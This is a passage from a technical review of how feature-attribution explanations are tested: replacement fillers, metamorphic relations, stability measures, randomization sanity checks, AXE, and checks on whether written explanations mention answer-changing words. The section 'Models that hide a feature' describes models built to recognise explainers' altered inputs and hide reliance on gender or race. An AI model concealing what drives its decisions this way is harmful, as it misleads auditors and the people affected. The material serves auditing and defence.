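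ROAD replaces removed pixels with averages of their neighbours, so it depends on neighbouring pixels resembling each other. Words can't be averaged this way. Even in photographs, averaging can leave evidence behind. If part of a blue sky is removed, the gap is filled with blue, so a classifier that relies on blue sky loses little of the evidence it uses.

### Training the model to accept gaps

Another remedy is to leave the gaps unfilled and train the model to handle them. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* proposes doing this during the model's ordinary training. Each text appears twice in its batch with the same label, once complete and once with only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its words. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six text datasets. A team that releases the resulting model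 can test explanations of the same model people will use, but it has to plan for this before training.

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, start from a model that already exists. They fine-tune a copy of it on inputs with random parts missing, up to a fixed share *β* of the input. Random gaps reveal nothing about the class, so the copy can't learn the leak that affected ROAR, and one copy serves for every attribution method. The test then removes a random portion of the highlighted features, with a cap that keeps the total within *β*:

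share of the highlight removed = min(*α*, *β* × input length / highlight length)

where *α* is the share that the evaluator would like to remove. Suppose *α* is one half, *β* is 10%, and the explanation highlights 400 words of a 1,000-word document. Half the highlight would be 200 words, twice as many as the copy is used to losing. The formula lowers the share to a quarter, which is 100 words.

Zheng and colleagues checked their measure, F-Fidelity, by degrading an attribution method step by step with random changes, so they knew in advance how the versions should rank. On images, time series and text, F-Fidelity recovered this ranking better than earlier measures. The ordinary test sometimes scored completely random explanations above explanations that matched the known answer.

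If fine-tuning leads the copy to rely on different features than the original model does, a correct explanation of the original may fail the test. Fine-tuning also requires access to the model's weights, which a team usually lacks when it rents a language model from another company.

### Realistic images

Image generators can improve the filler without changing the classifier. Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, mask the top-ranked 10% to 50% of an image and use Stable Diffusion to paint in the classifier's second most likely class. The attribution earns points only if the classifier switches to that class. This rules out the odd predictions that simpler fillers can produce, such as "jigsaw puzzle" or "fountain".

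Tests that used common fillers often failed to separate real attributions from randomly chosen pixels. Cohen and colleagues rescaled each test's scores to run from 0 to 1 and measured the gap between the average attribution method's score and that of a random choice. For the network ResNet-50, the gap was 0.22 with an average colour, 0.26 with deletion, 0.43 with blur and 0.49 with inpainting. For AlexNet, an older network, it was only 0.07 with the average colour and 0.69 with inpainting. For a vision transformer, blur and average colour worked about as well as inpainting, with all three giving gaps between 0.54 and 0.59, but deletion gave 0.19.

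Cohen and colleagues regard a small distance as a fault in the test, but it would be the right result if the methods do no better than random pixels, as Hooker and colleagues had found for several common methods even after retraining. A test that separates methods more widely is therefore not necessarily more accurate. Cohen and colleagues also report that 22 people overwhelmingly preferred the maps their test ranked highest, but this is evidence only that the maps look plausible.

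Another weakness of the test is that part of the score comes from rerunning the same attribution method on the repainted image, so the method is partly used to evaluate itself. The generator can also change the classifier's answer by adding a new object, whether or not the original pixels mattered, which is partly why Cohen and colleagues stop at 50% of the image. Stable Diffusion is also slow, and it could draw only 661 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes well enough for ResNet-50 to recognise them.

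Picard and colleagues object to any generator that fills gaps to match the surroundings. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them. An explanation that points to the snow is correct, but it fails the test because the generator replaces the snow with more snow and the output stays the same. If the evaluator removes the dog instead, the generator fills the gap with snow, adding to the evidence that the classifier uses.

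A generator can even create the difference that the test is supposed to detect. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (D'Amicantonio and Bondarev, November 2026) studied systems that search surveillance video for crimes and accidents. One network summarises each video as a graph of agents, actions and outcomes. A generator then rebuilds the detector's input from the graph with some nodes missing. Removing the chains that lead to an outcome lowered the accuracy of six detectors by between 4.23 and 6.78 points, measured as area under the curve. Removing the same number of random nodes had little effect, ranging from a gain of 1.45 points to a loss of 1.13.

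D'Amicantonio and Bondarev then trained another generator with the added goal of producing clearly different output when those chains were missing. With this generator, removing the chains mattered more than removing random nodes for only one of the six detectors. Random removals also did heavy damage, because the generator performed poorly on any graph that wasn't in its training data. Their working version also depends on this kind of training. They trained its graph network to change its summary when outcome chains disappear, and without that goal neither kind of removal had much effect.

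### Text from other examples

For text, an evaluator can replace removed words with words from other examples. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) call this retrieval infill and compare it with deleting the words. They tested seven small language models (1.5 to 8 billion parameters) on four English tasks with 500 examples each. The tasks used short film reviews (SST-2), long film reviews (IMDB), pairs of sentences where the model judges whether one follows from the other (e-SNLI), and news items to be classified by topic (AG News). The explanations came from gradients or from attention, the weights a language model uses to combine information from different words.

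The test keeps the top-ranked 20% of the words and removes or replaces the rest, so it is a form of sufficiency. The score is the share of the original prediction that survives:

retention = [*s*(kept words) − *s*(empty text)] / [*s*(full text) − *s*(empty text)]

where *s* is the model's score for its original answer. In their worked case, a model rates "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive with a score of 0.78. Attention selects "gorgeous" and "seductive", which score 0.72 alone, and an empty text scores 0.50. Retention is (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50), or 0.79. The evaluator then repeats the test with 50 random sets of the same number of words. If the explanation beats 46 of them, its win rate is 92%. In the same illustration, the win rate falls to 44% when other reviews supply the missing words, after a filter has removed words that would give away the label.

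This table gives the win rates for attention, first under deletion and then under infill. Randomly chosen words would win about half the time.

| Model | SST-2 | IMDB | e-SNLI | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 60.6 / 52.4 | 44.0 / 38.3 | 64.0 / 68.2 | 70.8 / 73.2 |
| LFM2 | 45.4 / 45.5 | 50.3 / 49.4 | 66.6 / 65.5 | 57.0 / 51.1 |
| Llama 3.2 | 53.2 / 52.7 | 71.3 / 91.8 | 86.4 / 42.6 | 56.0 / 56.9 |
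| Llama 3.1 | 53.2 / 51.5 | 52.5 / 75.3 | 85.2 / 74.0 | 47.5 / 49.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 68.4 / 59.6 | 94.9 / 96.3 | 77.3 / 77.5 | 62.2 / 59.8 |
| Mistral | 57.5 / 56.1 | 83.8 / 89.8 | 71.1 / 67.5 | 51.7 / 42.7 |
| DeepSeek | 62.2 / 53.9 | 84.6 / 80.5 | 63.7 / 65.5 | 49.4 / 46.7 |

The largest gap is for Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, where attention beats 86.4% of random controls under deletion but only 42.6% under infill. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that faithfulness depends on the replacement rule and that a single score can't express it. Only four of the 28 gaps in the table exceed ten points, though, and the median is about three. The two rules give results on opposite sides of 50% in three cases, and in one of those they differ by less than a point. Deletion usually gives the higher figure on the three tasks with short texts, but infill does for four of the seven models on long reviews, perhaps because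 deleting 80% of the words in a long review damages it so badly.

Under deletion, explanations did worse than random in 18 of the 56 English settings (seven models, four tasks and two attribution methods). Fourteen of those 18 settings used gradients. In one review containing "gorgeous, witty, seductive", the gradient method selected "a" and did worse than every control. Only two of the 18 settings have win rates below 40%. The confidence intervals reported for other settings extend two to six points on either side, so a win rate of 47% or 48% is hard to tell from chance.

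Other choices mattered at least as much as the choice between deletion and infill. In a small trial with GPT-2 on SST-2, attention's win rate was 59.8% under deletion but about 13% when a placeholder token replaced the removed words. On e-SNLI, the win rate of GPT-2's gradient explanations ranged from 14.7% to 68.6% depending on the prompt's wording.

Basu and Chakraborty also measured how much the explanations overlapped with the words that people had marked as important in e-SNLI. Across three models and both attribution methods, the correlation between this overlap and the win rate never exceeded 0.04 in absolute value. This result fits the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness, and it conflicts with Cohen and colleagues' view that one test can identify both. The evidence is limited because it covers one dataset and each input's win rate is a noisy estimate from 50 controls.

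### What a win rate can show

A 92% win rate on one input sounds conclusive, but it isn't. Basu and Chakraborty calculate a *p*-value, the probability that randomly chosen words would do at least as well against the controls:

*p* = (1 + number of controls that match or beat the explanation) / (number of controls + 1)

If an explanation beats 46 of 50 controls, four do at least as well, so *p* = 5/51, or about 0.10. A random explanation would do as well on roughly one input in ten, or about 49 of the 500 in each dataset. An explanation has to beat at least 49 of the 50 controls to get below the usual threshold of 0.05.

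An average over many inputs is much stronger evidence. The 86.4% for Llama 3.2 under deletion has a 95% confidence interval of 82.1% to 90.7%, so chance is unlikely to explain it, but the strange inputs that deletion creates still might.

Too few controls can also hide a real effect. In a separate experiment on BERT, an older language model, Basu and Chakraborty used 100 controls, which makes 1/101 the smallest possible *p*-value. They then used the Benjamini–Hochberg method to correct for testing many inputs at once, limiting the expected share of false positives to 10%. With 500 inputs, no input can be significant under this method unless at least 50 qualify together. This may be why the reported share of significant inputs was exactly 0% in 17 of 20 settings. More controls would remove this barrier by allowing smaller *p*-values.

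### When two replacement rules agree

Basu and Chakraborty recommend running both deletion and infill, and treat agreement between the two as strong evidence. They offer little support for this. They examined four reviews in which the gradient had picked a word such as "a" rather than the adjectives, and both rules gave a win rate of 0%. They also cite two settings where both rules gave high win rates, but they offer no independent evidence that those explanations were faithful.

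Agreement between deletion and infill is informative only if the two rules go wrong in different ways. The insertion rankings that Picard and colleagues studied agreed across fillers because every test began with a very strange image. Deletion and infill could also agree because of a shared flaw. For example, an explanation might highlight the adjacent words "not good", which stay readable under either rule, while the random controls keep scattered words that make little sense together. The explanation could then score better than the controls under both rules without having found the words the model used.

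Removing the same number of features therefore doesn't guarantee the same disturbance. D'Amicantonio and Bondarev measured how far each removal moved the detector's input. Random removals moved it about as far as the targeted ones, or farther, but did much less damage. It is therefore unlikely that the targeted removals did more damage only because they changed the input more.

Disagreement doesn't show which rule is right, either. Llama 3.2's result on e-SNLI might mean that a few words are enough for the model on their own but not alongside competing words, or that the borrowed text formed a new pair of sentences with a different correct answer. Basu and Chakraborty suggest treating the two win rates as bounds, but a better test might give a figure outside that range.

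SmoothGrad's results vary widely across tests. Cohen and colleagues found that it ranked first on convolutional networks under deletion, blur and average colour, but behind Grad-CAM or FullGrad, two other gradient-based methods, under inpainting. It did no better than random pixels in Hooker and colleagues' retraining test, while its integrated-gradients version led its group under ROAD. These studies used different networks and photographs, so the filler can't be responsible for all of the variation. Still, a team that ran only one of these tests would have got a clear but possibly wrong answer.

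Agreement between the two replacement rules is stronger evidence when both have also passed a test with a known answer. An evaluator can use Zheng and colleagues' procedure to degrade an explanation in steps. If either rule does not rank the degraded versions below the original, its agreement with the other adds little evidence.

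## Which perturbations expose which faults in an attribution?

Removing features in order of importance mainly tests whether an attribution ranks them correctly. An attribution with the right ranking can still mislead, for example if its scores are the wrong size, or if an untrained model would get nearly the same scores. Detecting each fault requires its own perturbation, and each of these perturbations can make a correct attribution look faulty.

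### Ranking, low scores and proportion

Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, borrowed a technique from software engineering. A tester who doesn't know a program's correct output can still check how two of its outputs should relate. For example, a program that calculates distances should give the same answer from Oslo to Bergen as from Bergen to Oslo. Testers call such a rule a metamorphic relation. Spieker and colleagues wrote five for attributions:

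1. **Ranking.** Shifting a feature with a higher score changes the output more than shifting one with a lower score by the same amount.
2. **Agreement between models.** If two models have the same top feature, shifting it moves both outputs in the same direction.
3. **Disagreement between models.** If two models have different top features, each responds more strongly to its own top feature than the other model does.
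4. **Low scores.** Shifting a feature with a score near zero changes neither the prediction nor the explanation by more than a set tolerance.
5. **Proportion.** Shifting the top two features changes the output in roughly the same ratio as their scores.

They trained 85 candidate models on each of two tabular datasets, one of California house prices (8 features) and one of red wine quality ratings (11 features). They kept only the models whose error was within 15% of the best. This left 16 for housing and 27 for wine, all made of decision trees, so the results don't cover the linear models and neural networks among the candidates. They explained 50 test inputs for each dataset with SHAP and LIME. The table shows how often each relation failed.

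| Relation | Housing, SHAP | Housing, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| Agreement between models | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| Disagreement between models | 76% | 72% | 66% | too few cases |
| Low scores | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| Proportion | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

The ranking figures look mild partly because they compare only the highest-scored feature with the lowest-scored one. Spieker and colleagues also correlated the scores with the output changes across all features. The average rank correlation was 0.63 for SHAP and 0.71 for LIME on housing, but only 0.29 and 0.31 on wine, compared with about zero for random scores. On wine, the attributions usually distinguished the top feature from the bottom one but ordered the features between them poorly.

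Between 26% and 33% of the low-scored features still mattered by the study's standard, meaning that shifting them changed either the prediction or the explanation. Some of these features may therefore have changed other features' scores without affecting the prediction. Random scores failed this relation every time, presumably because each new random explanation differs from the last.

Attribution scores were not proportional to the effect of a shift in 33% to 70% of cases, so a score of 0.8 often did not mean twice the effect of a score of 0.4.

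The high failure rates for disagreement between models are based on few cases, since only 3% to 12% of model pairs had different top features. Both models in a pair must meet the condition, so about 75% of these pairs would fail if the explanations were unrelated to sensitivity, which is close to the observed 66% to 76%. Spieker and colleagues conclude that when SHAP gives two equally accurate models different top features, the difference often comes from SHAP rather than the models. LIME gave all 27 wine models the same top feature, which could mean that this feature dominates or that LIME fails to show differences between the models.

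### Correct scores can fail these tests

Suppose a lender's risk score is *f* = 3*a* + *b*, where *a* is missed payments and *b* is debt. The lender measures each relative to its average, so both means are 0. An applicant has *a* = 0 and *b* = 2.

| | Missed payments (*a*) | Debt (*b*) |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP score | 0 | 2 |
| Change in *f* after adding 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Size of the change in *f* after resetting to the mean | 0 | 2 |

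The SHAP scores are correct. They measure how far each of the applicant's figures moves the risk score from that of an average applicant, so an average number of missed payments gets a score of zero. Shifting a figure, by contrast, measures how sensitive the risk score is to that figure, as adding noise did in the earlier linear example.

This explanation is correct but violates three of the five relations. The top-ranked feature has a score of 2 and changes the output by 1, while the bottom-ranked feature has a score of 0 and changes it by 3. The changes therefore don't follow the ranking, a feature with a score of zero affects the output, and the changes aren't proportional to the scores. Resetting each feature to its mean would make the test agree with SHAP, but this nearly repeats SHAP's own calculation, so passing would be weak evidence. An evaluator therefore has to decide first whether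 people will read the scores as contributions or as sensitivities.

The study doesn't show how many of its violations came from this mismatch. LIME's failure rates on the three relations were equal to or lower than SHAP's, which would be consistent with the mismatch, because LIME estimates how the output changes near the input and a shift measures something similar. Decision trees can cause false alarms too. Their output changes in steps, so a shift that crosses no threshold doesn't change the output, even if the model relies heavily on the shifted feature. Spieker and colleagues say that a violation doesn't necessarily mean the explainer failed, and that their results depend on the size of the shift.

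### Instability under small changes

If a lender refuses two applicants whose incomes differ by one pound and who are otherwise identical, they should get the same reasons. Researchers call this property stability and measure the lack of it as *sensitivity*. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, credit the first formal measure to Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola in 2018:

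sensitivity = largest value of ‖*e*(*x*) − *e*(*x*′)‖ / ‖*x* − *x*′‖, over inputs *x*′ close to *x* with the same predicted class

Here *e*(*x*) is the list of scores for input *x*, and ‖ ‖ is the size of a difference between two lists.

An explanation can be stable without being faithful. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) converts sensitivity to a score from 0 to 1, with 1 meaning that small random noise doesn't change the explanation. The gradient of a linear model scores 1, as it should, because the weights are the same everywhere. But an explanation that gave missed payments as the main reason for every refusal would also score 1.

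An unstable explanation isn't necessarily wrong either, because the model's own behaviour may have changed. The earlier loan model, for example, outputs the larger of two credit bureaus' numbers. If A is 0.70 and B is 0.69, only A affects the output, so the gradient is 1 for A and 0 for B. If B rises to 0.71, only B affects the output and the scores swap. The gradient is correct in both cases and the output has moved by just 0.01, but the sensitivity is at least 1.41 / 0.02, or about 71.

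Agarwal and colleagues tried to allow for such changes by dividing the percentage change in the scores by a measure of how much the model changed. One version uses the network's internal activations. If the network computes the same answer in a different way, its activations should change a lot, so a large change in the scores counts for less. Another version uses the raw output and needs no access to the network's internals, but the bureau example would still count as a fault because the output hardly changes. Percentage changes are also unreliable when a score starts at or near zero, as B's did.

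They compared seven methods, one of which assigned scores at random, on data about lending, bail and income. No method was completely stable, but SmoothGrad beat the others by 12.7% on average on the two versions that allow for the model's behaviour. The bureau example may show why. With enough noise, A is the larger number in about half of the copies that SmoothGrad averages, so both bureaus get a score near 0.5 before and after the change in B. These scores are stable, but they hide that one bureau alone determined this applicant's result.

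In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) found signs of the same trade-off on images. SmoothGrad was the second most stable method but had the lowest faithfulness correlation, while integrated gradients was less stable and more faithful. They also showed that a stability test can easily measure the classifier's weakness instead of the explainer's. For one image, noise of up to 0.05 per pixel changed the predicted class of about half the noisy copies, and noise of up to 0.06 changed 85%.

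Kiourti and colleagues count two images as similar only if the classifier also gives them similar raw scores for the predicted class. They trained a generator for each image to produce similar ones, which took 46 seconds for a small photograph and about three minutes for a chest X-ray. They then compared a well-trained CIFAR-10 network (83.9% accurate) with a badly trained one (56.9%). The older sensitivity measure ranked integrated gradients last for the first network and fourth for the second, but the new measure ranked all the methods in the same order for both.

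However, their examples let the raw score differ by as much as 5. If the scores for the other classes stay the same, a fall of 5 takes the classifier's confidence from 99.9% to about 87%, so "similar" is a loose description. A narrower limit would make it easier to tell whether the explainer or the model caused a change in the explanation, although the bureau example shows that a model can give nearly the same output for different reasons.

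*Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026) describes a filter for tabular data that requires less computation. It tests systems that detect attacks on internet-connected devices, using 50 harmless and 50 hostile traffic records. The test makes ten copies of each record and alters only continuous traffic statistics, such as rate and packet size, with changes scaled to 1% of each feature's interquartile range (the spread of its middle half). It keeps up to five copies that have the same predicted class as the original and similar confidence. It then compares both the top five features and the sizes of all the scores. The two comparisons can give different results because scores can change substantially without changing the top five.

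For some methods, the two sources of change can be separated mathematically. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) modifies integrated gradients by weighting some points on its path to the input more than others. When the input changes slightly, the scores can change because the model responds differently or because the method's weights shift. The paper derives a separate upper limit for each effect. Raising one of the method's settings lowers the limit on the weights' effect and leaves the other limit unchanged. Across eleven image networks, the method was on average about 47 times as stable as the next best, with comparable results on tests of the ranking.

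LIME and sampled versions of SHAP also vary from run to run because each run draws new samples. An evaluator can measure this variation by explaining the unchanged input several times, and should count only instability that exceeds it.

A reverse test checks for explanations that change too little. Manna and Sett (2024), in *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, search for small edits to a text that flip the model's decision. They replace words with close synonyms, misspell them, or change names and numbers, and keep only edited texts that the model classifies with at least 70% confidence. They argue that a different output implies different reasoning, so the explanation should change as well. The test scores each pair of explanations with a distance that is 0 for identical rankings, 0.5 for unrelated ones and 1 for reversed ones.

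The argument is weakest near a decision boundary. If an edit lowers a loan applicant's predicted risk from 0.501 to 0.499, the refusal becomes an approval even though the model's reasoning has barely changed. The confidence threshold removes many such cases, but random scores can still get about 0.5 on this test, so it also needs a random control. Manna and Sett describe the test as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

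### Scores that don't depend on the trained model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced the weight-randomization test for images:

1. Compute the attribution map with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the last layer with random numbers and compute the map again.
3. Randomize the next layer as well, and continue towards the input until no trained weights remain.
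4. After each step, measure how similar the new map is to the original.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" randomized single layers of a trained network while leaving the others intact. In a second test, it retrained the network on shuffled labels. If an attribution for a CT scan looks the same after the network is retrained on shuffled diagnoses, it can't show how the scan relates to the real diagnosis. The second test suits loan models made of decision trees, which have no layers of weights to randomize.

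Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed as the weights became random. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it passes the gradient back through the network, hardly changed. Integrated gradients maps still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers had become random, because the method multiplies gradients by the input, which preserves the input's shape. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that some widely used methods depended on neither the model nor its training data.

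Later work weakened that conclusion, partly because of how the maps had been compared. Adebayo and colleagues had already noticed that when they kept the signs of the scores, the correlation for integrated gradients fell to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers. The method seemed to fail only when they ignored the signs. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, then proved that pure noise does extremely well on the test under a common similarity measure. Two unrelated random maps have almost no similarity, which counts as strong dependence on the model. Gradients are often noisy, so they score better for a reason unrelated to faithfulness.

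Randomizing from the top also leaves part of the model in place. Binder and colleagues write a partly randomized network as

*f*(*x*) = *g*(*φ*(*x*))

where *φ* is the lower layers, which keep their trained weights, and *g* is the upper layers, which don't. If *φ* ignores the surface of a lake, no version of *g* can respond to it. A correct explanation gives the lake a low score before and after randomization, so the two maps should remain partly similar. Networks with skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged, keep even more of their behaviour. When Binder and colleagues randomized single layers of one such network, its outputs for 1,000 classes still correlated with the original outputs.

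These flaws help explain why randomization tests conflict with tests that change the input. When Binder and colleagues covered image regions with blurred patches, guided backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients and integrated gradients, although it had done worse than both under randomization.

The task can also affect the result. If a picture contains only one object, most attributions will highlight it, whatever the network has learned. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with more than one object and trained one network to classify the shape and another to classify the digit. The maps then highlighted the object that determined the label and looked different from those of a random network, and guided backpropagation passed this version of the test.

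Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two revisions. The smooth version averages each map over about 50 slightly noisy copies of the input before comparing maps, and randomizes the network from the bottom up. This removes some of the advantage of noisy methods, but it costs more computation and makes plain gradients resemble SmoothGrad. The efficient version computes only two maps, one for the trained network and one for a fully random one, and measures how much more complex the second is:

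score = (entropy of the random network's map − entropy of the trained network's map) / entropy of the trained network's map

Entropy here measures how evenly the scores spread over a set of ranges. If the original scores fall equally into two ranges, their entropy is ln 2, or 0.69. If the random network's scores fall equally into four ranges, their entropy is ln 4, or 1.39, and the test score is 1. Pure noise has about the same entropy for both networks, so its test score is near zero. The formula ignores where the scores are, so a map that moved to entirely different pixels but kept the same mix of values would also get zero.

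The efficient version ranked guided backpropagation above plain gradients, reversing the 2018 result. Hedström and colleagues then checked how consistently each version behaved under minor and severe disturbances. One of the revised versions came first in all 16 comparisons, but the winning scores were only 0.55 to 0.74 out of 1. Random attributions usually scored lower under the efficient version than under the original test, but they still beat some real methods in a few settings.

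All the methods tested changed at least somewhat when the weights were randomized. The test is therefore useful for rejecting an attribution that doesn't change at all, but poor for ranking those that do. Evaluators still use it as a graded score. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomizes ten layers and reports one minus the absolute correlation between the maps before and after randomization. Noise would score close to 1, and a map whose signs had all reversed would score 0.

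### Models that hide a feature

A model's owner might want its explanations to mislead. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that this is possible because LIME and SHAP send the model altered inputs that look unlike real data. An altered loan application might combine an age of 22 with 30 years in the same job. Slack and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier to recognise such inputs and used it to switch between two models:

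output = biased model's answer if the input looks real, harmless model's answer otherwise

Slack and colleagues built a classifier that applied a biased model to real applicants in a German credit dataset and a harmless model to altered inputs. The biased model used only gender, while the harmless one used the size of the loan repayments relative to income. Because LIME and SHAP rely on altered inputs, they mostly described the harmless model. Slack and colleagues did the same with race on two crime datasets, and report that standard versions of LIME and SHAP never flagged the sensitive feature as important.

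Many perturbation tests have the same weakness. If an evaluator checks LIME's explanation by adding similar noise to the repayment feature, the harmless model again produces the output, and the explanation passes. Hsia and colleagues' wrapper also exploited the difference between altered and ordinary inputs, raising comprehensiveness scores by detecting missing words.

As a precaution, the evaluator can train a classifier to distinguish the test's altered inputs from stored ones, as Slack and colleagues did. If the classifier succeeds, a model could also tell them apart, and the evaluator needs more realistic replacements. If it fails, hiding a feature this way is harder, though a better detector might still work.

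### Testing with real inputs only

Another approach is to stop altering inputs. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, introduced AXE, which works only with stored inputs and the model's outputs for them. The test follows these steps:

1. Take the *n* features with the largest scores in the explanation of one input.
2. Find the *k* stored inputs that are most similar on those features, ignoring all others.
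3. Use the model's most common output for these neighbours to guess its output for the input.
4. Repeat this for every input. The AXE score is the share of correct guesses.

Suppose a lender's model secretly bases its decisions on gender, and *n* is 1. If the explanation ranks gender first, the neighbours are applicants of the same gender, and the guess is almost always right. If it ranks repayments first, the neighbours include both men and women, and the guess is often wrong. The test never gives the model an altered input, so it can't trigger the model's harmless answers.

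*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) sets out three principles for tests of explanations. A score should be able to favour different explanations for different inputs, and for different models. It should also ignore how the model behaves on inputs outside the real data. Tests that alter features violate the last principle. Rawal and colleagues also argue that these tests favour explainers that work in the same way. They point out that the right choice of perturbation can make such a test match SHAP or LIME exactly and give that explainer a perfect score. This objection is weaker when the two replacement rules are chosen separately.

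The 2026 paper tested AXE on ten models built with Slack and colleagues' method. For each model, it compared a correct explanation, which put the protected feature first, with false ones that put a harmless feature first. AXE scored the correct explanation higher for all ten models. A test that perturbed the most important feature failed on three models, and one that perturbed the least important features failed on seven. For one model that decided by race, AXE scored the correct explanation 0.968 and the false one 0.761, while the test that perturbed the most important feature scored them 0.006 and 0.035.

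Rawal and colleagues wrote these explanations by hand, each with a single important feature. The experiment shows that AXE can choose between a true and a false explanation when given both. An auditor usually has only the false one, whose score of 0.761 looks respectable on its own even though the model ignores the harmless feature for real people. The auditor would need to score every plausible feature and compare the results.

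AXE measures whether a feature predicts the output, not whether the model uses it. Suppose a model decides by race, and in 95% of cases an applicant's postcode reveals their race. An explanation that names postcode would score about 0.95, close to the score of the correct explanation. Changing an applicant's race but not their postcode would show which feature the model uses, but a deceptive model might respond differently to altered inputs. An evaluator who suspects concealment therefore has reason to use both AXE and perturbation tests, and to look for real applicants who differ in race but match in other respects.

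### Faults and false alarms

| Fault | Perturbation | Expected result for a sound attribution | Main false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong ranking | Shift the highest- and lowest-scored features by the same amount | The highest-scored feature changes the output more | The scores measure contributions relative to an average, and the shift measures sensitivity |
| Influential feature scored near zero | Shift each low-scored feature | The output barely changes | An influential feature is at its average value, so its contribution really is zero |
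| Badly scaled scores | Shift the top two features separately | The output changes are in the same ratio as the scores | The model responds in steps or curves, so the ratio depends on the size of the shift |
| Instability | Make small, realistic changes that preserve the class and confidence | The scores barely change | The model now relies on different features but gives nearly the same output |
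| Independence from the trained model | Randomize all the weights, or retrain on shuffled labels | The scores clearly change | The image has only one object, so even a random network's map highlights it |
| Concealed feature | None: use AXE to predict the model's outputs from real inputs | The top-scored features predict the outputs better than other features do | A correlated feature that the model ignores predicts the outputs just as well |

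## Does a written explanation mention the change that altered the answer?

Deletion tests need a score or a highlight for each part of the input, and a written explanation has neither. It can use words that appear nowhere in the input, or combine several facts in one sentence. An evaluator can still test it by changing the input in a known way:

1. Record the model's answer to the original input.
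2. Add or alter something, and run the model again in a fresh conversation.
3. Keep only the cases where the answer changes.
4. Check whether the explanation of the new answer mentions the change.

The evaluator then knows one thing that made a difference, so an explanation that leaves it out is incomplete.

### Inserted words

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, introduced a version of this test that inserts words. In one example, a model reads about a man in a black suit playing an instrument with his symphony and must decide whether this supports, contradicts or leaves open the statement "A tall person in a suit". It answers that the statement is open. When "suit" in the statement becomes "blue suit", the model switches to contradiction. The new answer makes sense because the man's suit is black, but the model's explanation,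 "A man is not a tall person", fails the test because it doesn't mention "blue".

Atanasova and colleagues tested versions of T5, a small language model, which they had trained to answer and explain on e-SNLI and two sets of common-sense questions. They inserted either random adjectives and adverbs or words from a second network trained to push the model towards a different answer. Each method tried four candidates at each of four places in the input. For one model on e-SNLI, random words changed the answer on 38.9% of inputs, and 60.4% of the explanations for those new answers left out the inserted word. The second network's insertions changed the answer on 56.7% of inputs, and 46.1% of the explanations for those new answers left them out. The researchers suspect that random words go unmentioned more often because they are rare in the dataset.

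With both kinds of insertion combined, between 31% and 59% of inputs, depending on the model and dataset, had at least one insertion that changed the answer but was not mentioned in the explanation. One such insertion is enough for an input to count, so trying more words would raise the figure. The figure doesn't measure how often the model's ordinary explanations are unfaithful, and two models can be compared only if the evaluator searched equally hard on both.

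An inserted word can also change the answer indirectly, by making the model focus on another part of the input. Atanasova and colleagues accept this possibility but argue that the explanation should still mention the word, since the answer changed when the word appeared. Random insertions also often produce strange sentences, and an out-of-distribution input can change the answer by itself. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) therefore used a GPT model to write 20 insertions for each input, so that they would fit the sentence.

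### How far the probabilities moved

*The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) identified two weaknesses in the original test. A model that repeats the entire input as its explanation always mentions the inserted word, so it gets a perfect score without showing which words mattered. The test also ignores how much the insertion changes the model's probabilities. An insertion that raises an answer's probability from 49% to 51% can count as influential, while one that raises it from 1% to 49% doesn't.

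Their version measures the impact of each insertion by adding up the changes over all possible answers:

impact = ½ × Σ |probability before − probability after|

*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* gives an example in which the text describes an older man sweeping the ground and another person entering a building, and the statement is that the man is outdoors. Qwen 2.5 gave a probability of 99.8% to "open" and 0.2% to "supported". With "greyish" added before "building", it gave 6.1% to "open" and 93.8% to "supported". The impact is ½ × (0.937 + 0.936), or 0.94. The new explanation mentioned only that the man was sweeping the ground.

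The score is the correlation between an inserted word's impact and whether the explanation mentions that word, measured over many insertions. A model that mentions words regardless of their impact scores about zero. The table shows both measures for Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, which gave its answer before its explanation.

| Dataset | Answer-changing words left out | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
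| e-SNLI | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| ECQA (common-sense questions) | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| ComVE (which sentence defies common sense) | 70.0% | 0.172 |

The explanations for ECQA score best on the original measure and worst on the correlation. Siegel and colleagues think this is because these explanations tended to be long and repeat much of the question. The explanations mentioned most of the inserted words, whether or not those words had influenced the answer.

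Many commercial models don't provide their probabilities, so *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* tried a simpler correlation that uses only whether the answer changed. Across 75 models, it accounted for 92% of the variation in the full correlation, compared with 9% for the original test.

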